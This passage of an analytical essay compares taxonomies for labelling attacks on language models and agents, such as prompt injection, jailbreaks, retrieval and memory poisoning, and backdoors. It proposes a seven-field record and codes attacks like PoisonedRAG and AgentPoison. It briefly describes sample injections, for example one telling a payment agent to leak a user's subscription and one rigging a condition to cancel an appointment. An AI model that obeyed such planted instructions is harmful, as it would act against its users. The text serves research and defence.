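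Even small labelling errors can change a result. When Damianakis and Psounis corrected for them, their estimate of the share of attacks in the LLMail-Inject competition that used social engineering fell from 67% to 59%, and their estimate for obfuscation fell from 69% to 63%. The competition still differed from the benchmarks in the same direction.

The F1 of 0.97 shows that the model reproduces one person's reading of the rules. It doesn't show whether the rules are reliable, which would require different people to reach the same labels with them. If the author treated every mention of a job title as a claim of authority and the model did the same, F1 would be high, but two outsiders with the same rulebook might disagree on those cases. Two runs of the model agreed with an F1 of 0.99 on classes, which shows only that the model is consistent. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they can't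 report reliability between human annotators.

### Which properties are hard to label?

Chang and colleagues had four OpenAI models classify 1,049 attacks and compared the results with human labels. Agreement was perfect on whether an attack comes in several parts and whether it needs decoding, but simple fixed rules assigned those labels, so they involved no judgement. The models had more trouble deciding whether an attack shares the topic of the user's task and whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content.

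In one case, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the attacker tells it to make another payment that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. A model labeled the attack "on-topic" because both tasks are payments, but the human label was "off-topic" because the payments have different purposes. In another case, the attacker tells an agent to cancel an appointment if the answer to a calculation is −1, then asks it to work out 0 − 1. The model labeled this attack "conditional", but the human label was "unconditional" because the attacker had made sure the condition would hold.

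Either answer would be reasonable in both cases, so an annotator needs a written rule. Chang and colleagues count hotel booking and flight booking as different topics, but suggest that companies could draw such boundaries to suit their own applications. That would help each company but make comparisons between companies harder, unless each published its rule with its labels.

They also excluded one property from the test, whether the system trusts the source, because they had not assessed which sources each system trusts. When a case lacks the facts needed for a label, their method marks it "insufficient information".

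### A record with seven fields

The record below combines ideas from these proposals with the distinctions between prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and backdoors. None of these researchers proposes it in this form, and nobody has measured how consistently people can fill it in.

| Field | Possible values | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | User, outsider, insider, supplier of data or models | Name whoever wrote the attack, not whoever passed it on |
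| Entry point | User's message, outside content, agent's memory, retrieval database, training data, weights | Give the first place that the attacker changes |
| Time of entry | During training, after training | Use the time when the material enters, not when it takes effect |
| Protection that fails | Safety training, ranking of instructions, checks on training data or weights, checks on stored facts | List every protection that has to fail |
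| Goal | Harmful answer, theft of data, unauthorized action, false or slanted answer, loss of service | Record what the attacker intends, and report the outcome separately |
| Persistence | One reply, one session, until someone deletes stored data, until someone replaces or retrains the model | Give the longest effect that the attacker intends |
| Trigger | None, phrase, topic, event | A fixed list of target questions is not a trigger |

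Each field in the taxonomy covers one property and can hold several values. Every field also allows "unknown". If a dataset leaves out the system prompt, for example, the entry is "unknown", because "none" would mean that no system prompt was used.

An attack with several steps may need a separate line for each step. If a single line listed "email" and "memory" as entry points and "theft" and "false answer" as goals, a reader could not tell which entry point went with which goal.

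The order of the tests can also matter. Damianakis and Psounis have annotators decode any hidden text first, because the other tests depend on the decoded text. Their six classes could form an eighth field for a red team that needs to know how attackers word their text.

### Three attacks in the record

Surveys and official lists file the following three attacks under different headings. The record describes each without choosing between those headings.

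| Field | Virtual prompt injection | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing headings | Prompt injection; backdoors and data poisoning | Training-phase backdoors; indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak; denial of service |
| Attacker | Supplier of training examples | Anyone who can add to the database | Anyone who can add to the agent's memory or database |
| Entry point | Training data | Retrieval database | Memory or retrieval database |
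| Time of entry | During training | After training | After training |
| Protection that fails | Checks on training data | Checks on stored facts | Ranking of instructions |
| Goal | Slanted answers | A chosen false answer | An unauthorized action, or a refusal in one benchmark |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains the model | Until someone deletes the passages | Until someone deletes the examples |
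| Trigger | Topic | None | Phrase |

A developer can learn what to clean up from the persistence field, but not from the names of the attacks. AgentPoison's goal differs between studies, so each record should describe an attack as a particular study used it, rather than the method in general.

AgentPoison was the hardest to code. Its planted examples show the agent what to do without giving it an order, so it isn't obvious that the ranking of instructions has failed. In the table, anything the agent takes as guidance on how to act counts as an instruction. PoisonedRAG supplies only a false fact, so that rule doesn't apply to it. Another annotator might define an instruction differently, and two or more people would have to code a sample independently to show whether the rule gives consistent results.

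### Translating between taxonomies

A crosswalk between taxonomies has to show how categories relate, as well as which ones look similar. Damianakis and Psounis' "obfuscation" seems to match Chang and colleagues' "transformation required", which covers instructions that a person must decode or translate to read. The two categories match for the coded command in HiddenLayer's PDF but not for two other ways of concealing text.

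| Concealment | Damianakis and Psounis | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command in code | Obfuscation | Transformation required |
| Invisible characters | Obfuscation | Hidden, but directly interpretable |
| Comment in a web page's code | Part of the delivery, so no class | Hidden, but directly interpretable |

A researcher who treated the two categories as equal would lose the attacks with invisible characters when translating in either direction. A useful crosswalk would show whether two categories are equal, one contains the other, or they only overlap, and would include an example that doesn't carry over. It would also list the version of each taxonomy.

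### Reporting success rates by field

Separate fields also make attack success rates less confusing. Researchers could report one rate for attacks that users type and another for attacks planted in emails, then regroup the same results by the protection each attack had to defeat. They would not have to decide whether a user who overrode an application's rules carried out a jailbreak or an injection.

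An attack that has to defeat two protections counts in both rates, so the groups can add up to more than the total. Properties can also occur together: if every email in a test were in code, a low success rate for emails might be due to the code instead of the route. Readers can check for this only if the researchers publish a record for each attack.

### Is it too early for a standard?

Attacks are still changing quickly, so a fixed list could soon be out of date. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*'s collection, the share of attack mentions that papers presented as new rose from 14.7% in the second half of 2024 to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. Benchmark designers might also test only the attacks that a standard lists.

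This is a good argument against fixing the list of techniques, but a weaker one against agreeing on fields. When researchers began to study malicious tool descriptions, for instance, the record would have needed only a new value for the entry point. Some changes would need new fields. Chang and colleagues suggest that future versions of their taxonomy might record whether an attack uses images or sound and whether it spreads between agents, and the seven fields above cover neither. Their two tests would be a reasonable way to decide when to add a field, as long as each version keeps the old labels available.

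### Do many fields leave too few cases?

Seven fields with four values each would give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, too many for any benchmark to test. Even Chang and colleagues' nine yes-or-no properties give 512 combinations.

Covering every pair of values is much easier. In theory, six attacks are enough for all 144 pairs in their taxonomy. In the first attack, every property has its common value. Each property then has its rarer value in three of the other five attacks, and no two properties use the same three. Any two of these groups share at least one attack, and each contains one that the other lacks. Together with the first attack, they therefore cover all four combinations of values for every pair of properties. There are ten ways to choose three attacks from five, which is enough for nine properties. In practice, some combinations are impossible, such as changing the memory of an agent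 that has none.

Nine properties with two values each give 512 combinations. Six attacks could cover every pair of values from different properties, but they would show only that someone had tried each pair. Estimating a success rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 attacks, so estimating one for every combination would take more than 50,000. A benchmark of 200 attacks, split evenly on each property, would have 100 attacks for each value. Researchers could then report a success rate for each value and plain counts for rare combinations.

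Filling in extra fields need not cost much. Chang and colleagues estimate that their cheapest model labelled all 1,049 attacks for $0.91, although people would still have to check the difficult properties.

### Will people give up the familiar words?

That seems unlikely. Willison doubted it in 2024, and the words are useful in headlines and conversation. Researchers can keep using them if they state which values in the record each word stands for.

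| Word | A narrow rule | A broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Safety training fails | Safety training or the ranking of instructions fails |
| Prompt injection | The ranking of instructions fails, and the text comes from outside content | The attacker's text reaches the model after training, by any route |
| Poisoning | The attacker changes training data | The attacker changes any stored data |
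| Backdoor | There is a trigger, and the behaviour is in the weights | There is a trigger, and the behaviour is in the weights or in stored data |

Under the narrow rules, virtual prompt injection is poisoning and a backdoor, but PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison get none of the four labels. Under the broad rules, all three are poisoning, and AgentPoison is also a backdoor, a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Two papers could therefore report different numbers of jailbreaks from the same records, but a reader could still convert one count into the other.
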